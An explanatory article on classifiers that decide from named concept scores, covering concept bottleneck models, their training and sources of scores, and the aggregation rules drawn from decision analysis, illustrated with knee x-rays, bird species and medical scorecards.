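# Classifiers that decide from concept scores: how they are built and whether they are transparent

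## What is a classifier that decides from concept scores?

A classifier that decides from concept scores assigns an input to a class in two stages. It first scores the input on a list of named concepts that a person would recognize, such as "bone spur" in an x-ray or "curved beak" in a photograph of a bird. It then computes the class using only those scores. Researchers build such classifiers in machine learning, where the best-known kind is the concept bottleneck model, and in operations research, where work on decisions with several criteria goes back at least fifty years.

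The usual alternative is a neural network that maps raw input directly to a class. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a radiologist who grades knee osteoarthritis with a model's help. She may want to check whether the model scored the gap between the bones as too narrow, or enter that the X-ray shows a bone spur and see whether the grade changes. She can't do either with a network that goes straight from pixels to grade, because nobody assigned any of its internal values to the gap or to bone spurs.

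### The two stages and their vocabulary

The model has the form f(g(x)). The concept predictor g turns the raw input x into k concept scores, one for each concept. Each score, usually between 0 and 1, gives the degree to which its concept is present. The aggregation rule f, which machine-learning papers often call the label predictor, turns the k scores into a class. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a model of this form whose developers trained its middle layer to match named concepts.

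The bottleneck can be very narrow. Koh and colleagues' knee model takes an x-ray of 512 by 512 pixels, about 262,000 brightness values. A large image network reduces these to ten scores for joint-space narrowing, bone spurs and hardened bone at different places in the knee, and a small network turns the scores into a severity grade on a four-level scale. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on these models, describes a similar design as typical: g is a deep network, while f is simple enough to read, often a weighted sum. A user can therefore follow the model from the scores onward, but must largely trust the step from pixels to scores.

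A classifier with two stages needs two measures of accuracy. Concept accuracy is how often the concept scores match the concept labels, and task accuracy is how often the predicted class is right. The two can differ widely. The bird classifiers that Koh and colleagues trained got about 97 percent of the concepts right on average and between 76 and 80 percent of the species. An ordinary network without concepts got about 82 percent of the species right.

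One reason for such a gap may be an incomplete list of concepts. A complete concept set contains all the information in the input that is needed to predict the class. Knab and colleagues write this condition as y ⊥ x | c, meaning that once the concepts c are known, the input x gives no further information about the class y. Suppose two species of sparrow agree on every listed attribute and differ only in a streak on the breast that the list omits. The set is then incomplete, and no aggregation rule can use correct concept values to tell the species apart. A developer can add a side channel that runs from the input straight to the class, but Koh and colleagues note that this channel may carry its own evidence about a listed concept, so that nobody can cleanly change that concept alone.

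Changing a concept in this way is called an intervention. A person replaces the predicted score with another value, and the model recomputes the class. In an example from Knab and colleagues, a model wrongly scores "bed" at 0.8 for a photograph of a living room. The user sets the score to 0, and the prediction changes to "living room" without retraining. Koh and colleagues distinguish changing a score inside the model from changing the world. If swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it, correcting a wrong swelling score can improve the predicted grade, but reducing the swelling in the patient's knee would not treat the arthritis. A CBM is designed to compute the class only from its concept scores, whereas an analyst explaining a black box has to search a trained network for traces of a concept.

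### From face attributes to concept bottlenecks

Machine-learning research on these classifiers began with recognizing attributes. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) tried to determine whether two photographs show the same person. Small changes in pose or lighting misled existing systems. They trained 65 separate classifiers for describable traits such as age, eyeglasses or a receding hairline. The 65 outputs for a face form its "trait vector," and a further classifier compares the vectors of the two photographs. On the standard test of the time, this method reduced the error rate by about 24 percent relative to the best earlier method. Each trait required at least 1,000 example faces, and online workers supplied more than 125,000 confirmed labels for under $5,000.

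Kumar and colleagues used named traits in that design because such traits stay stable when the pose or the light changes, not to make the decisions readable. The final classifier was a support vector machine with a radial-basis kernel, which draws a curved boundary through the space of scores and gives no list of reasons for its decisions.

Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, put attributes to another use, recognizing animals that appear in none of the training images. Their method learns attributes from other images and then relies on a verbal description of the new animal. For example, a model that has learned stripes from tigers and hooves from horses could recognize a zebra from its description. To test the idea, they assembled more than 30,000 images of 50 kinds of animal and a table that relates each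 kind to 85 attributes.

Neural networks trained end to end soon became more accurate than these systems, and according to Koh and colleagues, the two-stage design survived mainly where training examples were few. Their 2020 paper revived the design and showed that a developer can turn an ordinary network into a CBM by resizing one of its layers to k units and adding a training penalty for scores that don't match the concept labels. The resulting model can be nearly as accurate as the original or, on the knee x-rays, slightly more accurate. Interest grew slowly at first and then quickly. Of the CBM papers that Knab and colleagues surveyed, two date from 2020 and fifty from 2025.

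### Decision aiding with several criteria

Operations researchers arrived at the same form of classifier from a different starting point. Their field, multi-criteria decision aiding, helps people decide among alternatives that do well on some criteria and badly on others. *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding* (Hüllermeier and Słowiński, 2024) distinguishes three tasks: choosing the best alternative, ranking all of them, and sorting them into classes that run from worse to better. Sorting is classification with ordered classes, such as grades of arthritis, so it does not include classifying birds by species.

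The field's counterpart of a concept is a criterion, a named aspect on which a higher score counts in one known direction. "Bone spur" can be a criterion for severe arthritis, because a higher score is evidence for a higher grade. "Curved beak" is a concept but not a criterion for bird species, because it is evidence for some species and against others. Hüllermeier and Słowiński also repeat an older requirement that a family of criteria be exhaustive, which is close to what machine-learning researchers mean by a complete concept set.

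A house purchase shows how the parts fit together. Sebag (2022), in *NN-based Hierarchical Choquet Integrals*, compares five houses on seven attributes, among them floor area, price and the distance to downtown. One house offers 50 square meters right downtown for €400,000, another 500 square meters ten kilometers out for €1.5 million. For each attribute i, a utility function uᵢ turns the square meters, kilometers or euros into a degree of satisfaction between 0 and 1. The overall score is then

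F(x) = A(u₁(x₁), …, uₙ(xₙ)),

where the aggregation rule A never falls when one of the utilities rises. The utilities occupy the place of g in f(g(x)), and A occupies the place of f.

Scores alone settle a comparison only when one alternative dominates another, meaning it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Criteria usually conflict, so many pairs remain incomparable, and the aggregation rule has to reflect the decision maker's preferences. An analyst can elicit the rule directly by asking for its parameters, which Hüllermeier and Słowiński consider a heavy demand. To set the weights of a weighted sum, a home buyer must say how many square meters make up for one kilometer of distance, and the same trade-off has to hold for both small apartments and mansions. The analyst can also elicit the rule indirectly, by collecting examples of decisions, such as a dozen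 houses the buyer has sorted into good and bad, and searching for a rule that reproduces them. The rule may be a formula such as a weighted sum, a system of comparisons between pairs of alternatives, or a set of if-then statements.

A bird's species doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so a classifier can simply be wrong about it. Hüllermeier and Słowiński hold that a decision maker's preferences, by contrast, take shape during the analysis, which leaves the rule no prior truth to recover. The knee grades lie between these two cases. In the data that Koh and colleagues used, two expert readers graded each x-ray on a standard scale, and a third stepped in when they disagreed on certain points.

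Machine-learning researchers have put most of their effort into g and often left f as a plain weighted sum, while decision analysts have developed a wide range of rules for f and taken the scores as given. According to *Cutting the Black Box*, by Atienza, Bresson and colleagues, decision-aiding methods assume that the problem of connecting raw data to concepts is solved before learning starts. That is reasonable when the criteria are prices and distances, but a person or a model has to examine an x-ray to produce its concept scores.

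### CUB and CLIP

Much of the evidence about CBMs comes from one collection of bird photographs, known as CUB. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes the collection, which has 11,788 images of 200 species, gathered from Flickr. Online workers answered 28 multiple-choice questions about each image, such as which of 15 colors the belly was. Each possible answer is treated as a yes-or-no attribute, which gives 312 attributes per image. The workers also marked the positions of 15 body parts, which lets researchers check where in a picture the evidence for a concept lies.

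Most work on CBMs uses a reduced version of these labels. Koh and colleagues found the original labels noisy because a single worker without expertise in birds had labeled each image, and workers differed on, for example, whether a belly was red or reddish brown. They therefore took a majority vote within each species. For instance, if more than half of the crow images had the label "black wings", every crow image received it. They then dropped the attributes that fewer than ten species had after the vote, which left 112. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) call CUB the standard visual benchmark for CBMs and point out that the vote gives all images of a species identical concept labels, so a bird whose legs are hidden still has a labeled leg color, and males and females with different plumage get the same labels.

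CLIP is a tool for obtaining scores without such labels. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). It has two networks, one for images and one for text, which map their inputs to vectors in the same space. Each training step uses a batch of N matching image-text pairs. Training raises the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point in the same direction) of the N matching pairs and lowers it for the N² − N mismatched combinations. With batches of 32,768 pairs, each step includes about a billion mismatched combinations.

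Once the model is trained, a user can compare any picture with any phrase. Radford and colleagues compared pictures with class names and matched a well-known image network's accuracy on its original benchmark, without using any of the 1.28 million labeled images that network was trained on. Atienza and colleagues compared pictures with concept phrases instead, and used the similarity between an image and a word such as "striped" as the image's score on that concept. They passed these scores to Choquet integrals, a kind of aggregation rule from decision analysis that can give weight to combinations of criteria, and trained the integrals to imitate an existing image network. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) trains Choquet integrals on CLIP-based concepts as the classifier itself, without a network to imitate. In f(g(x)), CLIP is then used for g, and the Choquet integrals are f.

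### Three knee films

We can compare aggregation rules by applying them to the same invented example. A model scores knee x-rays on three concepts: joint-space narrowing (loss of the gap between the bones), bone spurs (outgrowths at the edge of the joint), and calcification (a mineral deposit in the cartilage). A score of 0 means the concept is absent, and a score of 1 means it is fully present.

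| Film | Joint-space narrowing | Bone spurs | Calcification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The choice of concepts is also simplified. Koh and colleagues left calcification out of their model because it is so rare in the real knee data.

The task is to decide which films count as severe. All three concepts are criteria, since a higher score on each indicates a more serious case. Film C dominates film A because it scores higher on all three, so any rule that respects the criteria and classifies A as severe must also classify C as severe. Film B has more bone spur than the other two but less narrowing, so dominance does not determine whether it is severe. The rest depends on the aggregation rule, which sets, for example, whether a nearly closed joint space is enough by itself or must be accompanied by a second sign.

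Whatever rule turns the scores into a decision, the two-stage form is meant to provide two benefits, which Saralajew and colleagues call interpretability and intervenability. A radiologist can see from the scores and the rule why the model classed a film as severe. If she notices that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can correct the decision by correcting that score.

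## How are the concept scores obtained?

A radiologist can correct a concept score only if she knows what the number means. A score of 0.5 for "bone spur" could mean that the model is unsure whether the x-ray shows a spur, or that the spur is small. Knab and colleagues allow for both readings, and some methods produce numbers that fit neither. A score's meaning depends on how a developer builds the concept predictor g. Someone has to choose the concepts, and the model has to learn which patterns in the input go with each one. For the first concept bottleneck models, people listed the concepts and labeled the training examples. Since then, developers have used language models and CLIP for much of this work. Some let the model find patterns first, and the patterns are named afterwards.

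### Scores learned from human labels

The most direct source of concept scores is a training set in which every example i has an input xᵢ, a class yᵢ and a label cᵢⱼ for each concept j. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training a model on such data, using 36,369 knee x-rays with concept grades from radiologists and the CUB bird photographs with their 112 attributes. Let L_Y be the penalty for a wrong class and L_C the penalty for a wrong concept score.

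In independent training, g and f never meet:

ĝ minimizes Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ), and f̂ minimizes Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ).

The aggregation rule f learns from correct concept labels, although in use it receives g's predictions, mistakes included. Sequential training fits g in the same way but then fits f to g's output:

f̂ minimizes Σᵢ L_Y(f(ĝ(xᵢ)), yᵢ).

This lets f adapt to g's weaknesses, for instance by giving little weight to a concept that g often gets wrong. Joint training fits both parts at once:

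f̂ and ĝ minimize Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ].

The number λ sets how heavily training penalizes wrong concept scores. As λ approaches 0, the model becomes an ordinary network, and as λ grows very large, it becomes the sequential model. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for the knees and λ = 0.01 for the birds, the values that gave the highest task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high.

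| Training | Knee grade error | Knee concept error | Species error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 0.240 | 0.034 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 0.243 | 0.034 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 0.199 | 0.031 |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 0.175 | 0.093 |

The knee figures are root-mean-square errors, so the best models typically miss the severity grade by less than half a step. The bird figures give the share of wrong answers. A standard network has no concept scores, so Koh and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to read the concepts from its internal values. These classifiers did clearly worse than the bottleneck models, which suggests that a network doesn't reliably develop the concepts unless someone trains it to.

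On the knees, the bottleneck costs no accuracy. On the birds, it costs about seven percentage points with independent or sequential training, and joint training recovers most of the loss. The reason is that only concept labels shape g in the independent and sequential models, while in the joint model a wrong species also changes g. The training signal that reaches the score ĉⱼ is

∂L_Y/∂ĉⱼ + λ ∂L_C/∂ĉⱼ,

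and with λ at 0.01, the concept label has only a hundredth of its usual weight in that sum. Consider again the two sparrows that share every listed attribute and differ in an unlisted streak on the breast. A joint model can reduce its species errors by scoring "brown wings" at 0.97 for one and 0.88 for the other. Both scores say that the wings are brown, so concept accuracy does not suffer, but f can now tell the birds apart. Researchers call this leakage: the score carries information beyond what its name says. Average concept accuracy would give no hint of it, and the joint bird model in fact had the lowest concept error of all.

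Even within this one study, the scores mean different things. The knee scores estimate a radiologist's grade, so a middling value means a moderate finding, whereas the bird scores estimate the probability that an attribute is present, so a middling value means the model is uncertain. In the sequential and joint bird models, f receives the logit, the unbounded value from which the model computes the probability. On that scale the sparrows' 0.97 and 0.88 become about 3.5 and 2.0, a difference that can easily affect a weighted sum.

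### Scores from the similarity of an image and a phrase

Few datasets have a label for every concept in every example. CLIP offers a way around this, because it can compare an image with any phrase. For an image x and a phrase tⱼ, the score is

sⱼ(x) = E_I(x) · E_T(tⱼ),

where E_I and E_T are CLIP's image and text networks. If both vectors have length 1, this product is their cosine similarity. The score is neither a probability nor an amount. It has no fixed value that means "absent," and it becomes informative only in comparison with the scores of other images for the same phrase.

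An early method combined this idea with a small number of labels. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a finished network and represent each concept as a direction vⱼ in the space of its internal vectors h(x). The score is the position of the image along that direction:

sⱼ(x) = h(x) · vⱼ / ‖vⱼ‖².

To find vⱼ from labels, they take 50 pairs of images with and without the concept, fit a flat boundary between the two groups, and use the direction perpendicular to it as vⱼ. The images can come from a different dataset than the one the classifier is for, so nobody has to label the training data with concepts. If the network is CLIP's own image encoder, the text vector of the phrase can replace vⱼ, and no images need concept labels. The phrases then come from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, such as that a cat has whiskers. Only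 the aggregation rule needs training on the task.

With eight dermatological concepts, Yuksekgonul and colleagues' model separated malignant from benign skin lesions almost as well as the original network. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, was 0.947, against 0.963 for the original. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, the original network was 70 percent accurate. The concept model was 52 percent accurate with 170 labeled concepts and 60 percent with a longer list of 527 phrases from ConceptNet. Phrases cannot always replace labels, however, because the researchers found that CLIP captures everyday concepts such as "thorns" but is less reliable on specialized ones such as "blue-whitish veil," a sign of melanoma.

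They also offer a hybrid version, which adds a second prediction made directly from h(x) and brings accuracy on CIFAR-100 back to 69 percent. In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) object that this effectively combines a concept model with an ordinary one, which makes it less interpretable. The objection seems right, since the hybrid no longer decides from its concept scores alone.

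ConceptNet covers specialized subjects poorly, so developers turned to language models for the list of concepts. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 for the most important features for recognizing each class, things commonly seen around it, and broader categories it belongs to. They then deleted phrases that were longer than 30 characters, too similar to a class name, nearly identical to another phrase, or not a good match for any training images. The filter on class names matters because a bottleneck that contains the concept "lemon" explains nothing about how the model recognizes lemons.

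Their method works with any image network, not only CLIP. It adds a linear layer that turns the network's internal vector into concept scores, and it trains that layer to imitate CLIP. For each concept, training compares the layer's scores for the training images with CLIP's similarities between those images and the concept's phrase. It standardizes both lists of numbers, cubes every entry, and maximizes the cosine similarity between the lists. Cubing gives the clearest examples the most weight, because an entry three standard deviations above the mean becomes 27 and an entry one standard deviation above it becomes 1. If the two lists match poorly on held-out images after training, the method drops the concept. A high score therefore means that the network represents the image much like the images that CLIP associates with the phrase.

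In this way Oikarinen and colleagues built the first CBM for ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. It used 4,505 concepts and reached 72.0 percent accuracy, compared with 76.1 percent for the standard network. To keep the decisions readable, they allowed only 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. The same restriction lowered the standard network's accuracy to 74.4 percent, so part of the loss came from the restriction rather than from the use of concepts.

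Yang and colleagues trained no concept predictor at all. Their system, LaBo, uses the CLIP product as it stands and puts its effort into choosing the phrases. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, a smaller language model splits them into short phrases, and a text search removes the class names. From the candidates S for a class, LaBo selects the set C with the highest value of

F(C) = α Σ_{c∈C} D(c) + β Σ_{s∈S} max_{c∈C} cos(s, c).

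D(c) is high when the phrase matches the images of only a few classes, so "has feathers" scores low when all the classes are birds. The β term is high when every candidate phrase is similar to at least one selected phrase, which keeps LaBo from choosing many phrases that mean the same thing. A greedy search that adds one phrase at a time comes provably close to the best set.

Across 11 datasets, LaBo averaged 63.4 percent accuracy with one training image per class, compared with 51.7 percent for a linear classifier on the same CLIP features. With all the training images, LaBo averaged 85.7 percent and the linear classifier 87.4 percent. GPT-3's pairing of phrases with classes gives LaBo's weights a useful starting point, but this matters less as the number of images grows. The pairings can also be wrong, as when GPT-3 described birds for the flower "bird of paradise" until Yang and colleagues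 changed the prompt.

LaBo's scores compare a phrase with one vector for the entire image, which is coarse for a detail like "olive-green upperparts." *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhong, Zou et al., 2026) gives each concept its own trainable query, which sets how much weight each image patch receives before the comparison with the phrase. Training raises the scores of phrases listed for the image's class and lowers the others, so class labels shape the concept scores, as they do in joint training. Without this part of the training, accuracy on CUB fell by less than one point, but the share of top-scoring concepts that GPT-4o judged relevant to the image dropped from 72 to 38 percent. So a model can classify well even when its scores describe the image badly. VLG-CBM (2024) instead counts a concept as present only if an object detector locates it in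 the image.

### Concepts discovered inside a network

A list written in advance may contain distinctions that the network never learned, and it may omit some that the network relies on. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, therefore extract the concepts from the network itself. They collect its internal activations in a matrix A, with one row for each image, and look for two smaller matrices such that

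A ≈ U Vᵀ.

The columns of V are the concept vectors, and U records how much of each concept every image contains. Schrodi and colleagues require all entries to be zero or positive, so each image becomes a sum of parts with nothing subtracted. The concept score is the normalized cosine similarity between the image's activation and the concept vector, minus a learned threshold, with negative results set to zero. On ImageNet, an average of 21 out of 3,000 concepts scored above zero per image, whereas a label-free model used more than 4,200. Accuracy was 79.0 percent, compared with 80.9 percent for the original network.

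These concepts initially have numbers but no names. When Schrodi and colleagues erased the blade from a picture of a chainsaw, the score of concept 1985 dropped sharply, which is good evidence that the concept relates to saw blades. Someone has to do this kind of investigation for each concept, which becomes impractical when there are thousands.

*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of concepts before naming any. Its concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts an internal vector into a long list of activations, nearly all of them zero. The network learns to reconstruct the vector from that list. It processes image patches or words individually, and a concept's score for the whole input is its highest activation across them, rescaled so that strongly and weakly activating concepts are comparable.

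An opaque classifier on the same features then serves as a teacher. In each round, the method finds the inputs where the current concepts are worst at reproducing the teacher's output, and looks for patches that the teacher uses but the concept model does not. From the concepts active in those patches, it adds the one that best accounts for the remaining error. On a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, the eleventh round added a toothed-chain concept that improved chainsaw recognition. An automated agent proposes names for the concepts only after selection ends, and can test those names by editing images.

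The resulting models came within two points of the teacher's accuracy on all six image datasets. On five of them, they needed 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier over the full autoencoder. A few dozen concepts are few enough for a person to review, but Stammer and colleagues note that no person or machine has yet verified the automatic names. They also point out that the method selects concepts for agreement with the teacher, so if the teacher recognizes skin cancer by a shortcut, the bottleneck will contain that shortcut.

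Sparse coding also takes a network's internal vector apart, but with a dictionary whose entries have a meaning from the start. It represents the image vector x as a combination Dz of a few dictionary columns by minimizing

‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₀,

where ‖z‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in z. The score of a concept is its coefficient in z. The usual algorithm, orthogonal matching pursuit, picks the concept whose vector points most nearly in the direction of x, subtracts the part of x that the concept explains, and picks the best match for the remainder. It recalculates all the coefficients after each pick. Concepts thus compete with each other, unlike in plain CLIP similarity. Once "dog" has accounted for most of a picture, there is little left for "puppy" to explain.

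Ordinary pursuit may still pick both "animal" and "vehicle" for a photograph of a cat. To prevent this, *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) arranges the concepts in a tree and fills the dictionary with differences between the vectors of neighboring concepts. The vector for "polar bear" minus the vector for "bear," for instance, should represent something like white fur. The search starts at the root and can move only to a child of the last concept chosen, but it keeps several candidate paths open so it can recover from an early mistake. On three image datasets, this method recovered the correct concepts more reliably than ordinary pursuit at similar accuracy. With few images per class, it was also the most accurate of the interpretable methods tested. However, each path ends at the class itself, so the explanation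 is closer to a place in a taxonomy than to a list of visible features.

*Concepts from Representations* (2026) combines these approaches. The method extracts concepts from a network's representation, and a multimodal language model summarizes and scores them. The method then selects some of the concepts for the bottleneck and uses sparse decomposition to rebuild each image's vector from them. A linear layer classifies the rebuilt vector.

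CUB permits a rough comparison between sources of scores, provided that we set each model against the opaque classifier its own testers used.

| Model | Source of the scores | Accuracy on CUB (%) | Opaque reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues, joint | Human labels for all images | 80.1 | 82.5 |
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues | 50 labeled pairs per concept | 58.8 | 61.2 |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | GPT-3 list, imitation of CLIP | 74.3 | 76.7 |
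| Yang and colleagues, as tested by Zhong and colleagues | GPT-3 list, CLIP similarity | 82.0 | 85.5 |
| Schrodi and colleagues | Discovered concepts | 74.6 | 76.7 |
| Zhong and colleagues | CLIP with trained attention | 89.1 | 85.5 |

Oikarinen and colleagues report that their model beats the post-hoc one by about 15 points on CUB, but the opaque models from which the two were converted differ by about as much. Each conversion lowers accuracy by roughly 2.4 points. Most of the differences in accuracy come from the image network, and the source of the concept scores has surprisingly little effect. The choice of concepts can matter a great deal, though. When Zhong and colleagues ran the post-hoc method on strong CLIP features, it reached only 56 percent. They describe it as drawing its phrases from ConceptNet, which probably explains the low accuracy, because ConceptNet contains little about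 the 200 bird species in CUB. Their own model beats its opaque reference, but that reference is a linear classifier on fixed features, while their model also learns which parts of the image to focus on.

### Scores for written text

More than 80 percent of the works that Knab and colleagues surveyed deal only with images. With text, a developer can ask a language model directly about each concept and define the score in plain words.

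Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, built such a system, AnalyticScore, to grade short exam answers. One of their sample questions asks how pandas and koalas are alike and how both differ from pythons. A language model first reads the students' answers, without their grades, and extracts 15 statements that such answers may contain. For each new answer, a language model labels every statement 2 if the answer paraphrases it directly, 1 if it does so partially, and 0 if it doesn't contain it. The system samples each label until one value has come up three times. Finally, a regression model adds up a learned weight for each statement and label and compares the total with cut-offs between the grades. Only this last step uses the human grades, so they can't affect the labels.

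Kim and colleagues tested the system on ten science and reading questions from American schools. They measured agreement with the human grades by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. This measure gives larger errors more weight.

| Grader | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Second human grader | 0.88 |
| Best opaque model, fine-tuned on graded answers | 0.78 |
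| AnalyticScore | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 with a rubric and sample answers | 0.63 |
| Text similarity to the same statements | 0.56 |

The last row shows an older method that Kim and colleagues ran with AnalyticScore's statements. It also ends in a regression, but its scores come from sentence similarity and matching phrases. The gap of 0.16 suggests that much of AnalyticScore's accuracy comes from asking a language model a well-defined question about each statement. AnalyticScore came within 0.04 of the best opaque model on science questions but fell 0.09 short on literature questions.

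Since the labels have definitions, people can apply them too. Seven annotators with teaching or doctoral experience labeled 50 answer-statement pairs in each of three subject areas. Kim and colleagues had trained a small open model on labels from a larger one, and its agreement with the annotators' majority was 0.90 in science, 0.72 in informational reading and 0.81 in literature. The small model did well on clear cases but badly on partial paraphrases. Kim and colleagues attribute the poor results to the ambiguity of that label and its rarity in the human ratings.

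Stammer and colleagues take the opposite approach to text with AnyBottle, which uses discovered patterns as concepts instead of answers to questions. When sorting news stories by topic on AG News, the model scored 90.4 percent with about 94 concepts, which was 0.2 points below its opaque teacher. When sorting sentences from medical abstracts by their role in the abstract, it scored 76.0 percent with 100 concepts and practically matched the teacher.

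Its concepts lose less accuracy than AnalyticScore's statements, though the tasks are too different for a strict comparison. But they are harder to interpret. To test how well words can describe them, one language model described each concept from the documents where that concept was most active, and another used the description to predict the concept's activity on new documents. The predictions correlated with the actual activity at 0.47 for the news and 0.53 for the abstracts. A teacher who disputes one of AnalyticScore's labels can check it by rereading the student's answer, but she would have much less to check against here, because the descriptions predict the concepts' activity only this well.

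### A vector for each concept

All the scores so far give the aggregation rule a single value per concept. *Concept Embedding Models* (2022) introduced a design in which each concept has a vector as well as a score. From the input, the network computes two vectors for concept j: vⱼ⁺, which represents the concept as present, and vⱼ⁻, which represents it as absent. A small scoring function, the same for all concepts, reads both and produces the score

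pⱼ = σ(w · [vⱼ⁺, vⱼ⁻] + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The score then mixes the two vectors:

vⱼ = pⱼ vⱼ⁺ + (1 − pⱼ) vⱼ⁻.

Suppose the vectors for "bone spur" in a knee x-ray are (2, 1) and (0, −1). A score of 0.5 gives the mixture (1, 0), and a score of 0.9 gives (1.8, 0.8). The aggregation rule receives the mixtures for all the concepts, joined end to end. All parts of the model are trained together, using human concept labels for the scores pⱼ and class labels for the whole model.

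The design matched or exceeded the task accuracy of networks without concepts. It can do this because its vectors carry information that the scores don't. The network computes vⱼ⁺ separately for each photograph, so the vector for "brown wings" can differ between a sparrow with a streaked breast and one without, even if the score is exactly 1 for both. An ordinary joint model would have to change the score to convey that difference, which the concept penalty discourages, but no penalty applies to the vectors. The vectors also provide more numbers to work with. At 16 per concept, the aggregation rule for CUB's 112 attributes receives 1,792 numbers instead of 112. This helps most when the concept list is incomplete, because the vectors can supply the missing information.

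A person can still correct the score. Setting pⱼ to 1 makes the model use only vⱼ⁺, and setting it to 0 makes it use only vⱼ⁻. To prepare the model for this, training randomly replaces some predicted scores with the true labels. If a radiologist enters that the x-ray shows a bone spur, the model uses vⱼ⁺, which the network has computed from the image, and she has no direct way to see what else about the knee that vector encodes.

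## How does a weighted sum turn scores into a class, and how readable is it?

Whatever the source of its scores, a concept bottleneck model usually combines them in the same way. Linear layers are by far the most common aggregation rule among the models that Knab and colleagues surveyed. Such a layer has one weight for each pair of class and concept. The total for class y is

s_y = b_y + Σⱼ w_yj cⱼ,

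where cⱼ is the score of concept j, w_yj is its weight for the class, and b_y is a constant. The softmax function turns the totals into probabilities that add up to 1,

P(y) = exp(s_y) / Σ_z exp(s_z),

and the model predicts the most probable class. With only two classes, such as "severe" and "not severe," one total and a threshold are enough.

If narrowing, spurs and calcification each have a weight of one third, film A from the earlier knee example gets (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5, film B also gets 0.5, and film C gets 0.8. With a threshold of 0.6, the classifier labels only C severe. Changing the weight of calcification can't separate A from B, because both score 0.5 on it. Their totals differ by 0.4 × (weight of narrowing − weight of spurs), so A and B tie whenever those two weights are equal.

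Unequal weights break the tie, but a high score on one sign can still fully make up for a low score on another, at a fixed rate. Suppose a radiologist considers moderate findings on both signs more serious than a strong finding on one. She would rank film B above film A, and also above a third film with A's scores swapped (0.1 for narrowing and 0.9 for spurs). No weighted sum can produce this ranking, because B's total is always the average of the other two and so cannot exceed both.

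A weighted sum is easy to calculate by hand. If each weight is one third, raising the spur score by 0.3 adds 0.1 to any film's total, and a reader knows this before seeing the film.

### Fewer weights and whole-number points

A linear layer that predicts CUB's 200 species from 112 attributes has 22,400 weights, which is too many to read. Developers therefore fit the weights with a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. The L1 penalty adds λ Σ|wⱼ| to the training loss. Each unit of weight costs λ however small the weight already is, so a concept keeps a nonzero weight only if it lowers the loss by more than that. A squared penalty behaves differently, because its cost almost vanishes near zero, and it leaves many small weights in place. The elastic net mixes the two:

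λ [ α Σ|wⱼ| + (1 − α)/2 Σ wⱼ² ].

Yuksekgonul et al. and Oikarinen et al. both fitted their final layers this way, which kept the label-free model's list of weights short.

Medicine and criminal justice have long used an even simpler form, the point system. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, trace it to early scores for parole decisions, which gave a prisoner 0 to 21 points. CHADS₂, a stroke risk score, gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for a past stroke. A doctor can memorize it and work out in her head how one more condition would change the score.

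Rounding the weights of an L1 model is a poor way to build such a system. The penalty also shrinks the weights that it keeps, and rounding then discards more information. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the weights 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 become 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. RiskSLIM, an earlier method, searches directly for the whole-number weights that minimize

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ sᵢ)) + λ · (number of nonzero weights),

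where yᵢ is +1 or −1 and sᵢ is the total for example i. The search divides the problem into smaller ones, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of features. FasterRisk takes minutes instead. It adds one feature at a time while keeping the ten best partial models, collects other models that fit almost as well, and then multiplies each model's weights by various constants before rounding. The constant affects only the table that converts points into risks, so the user still sees small whole numbers.

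Liu and colleagues print two of the resulting scorecards for judging whether a breast lesion is malignant.

| Feature | Points on card 1 | Points on card 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Oval shape | −2 | |
| Irregular shape | 4 | 4 |
| Circumscribed (sharply outlined) margin | −5 | −5 |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin | 2 | 2 |
| Age 45 or over | | 1 |
| Age 60 or over | 3 | 3 |

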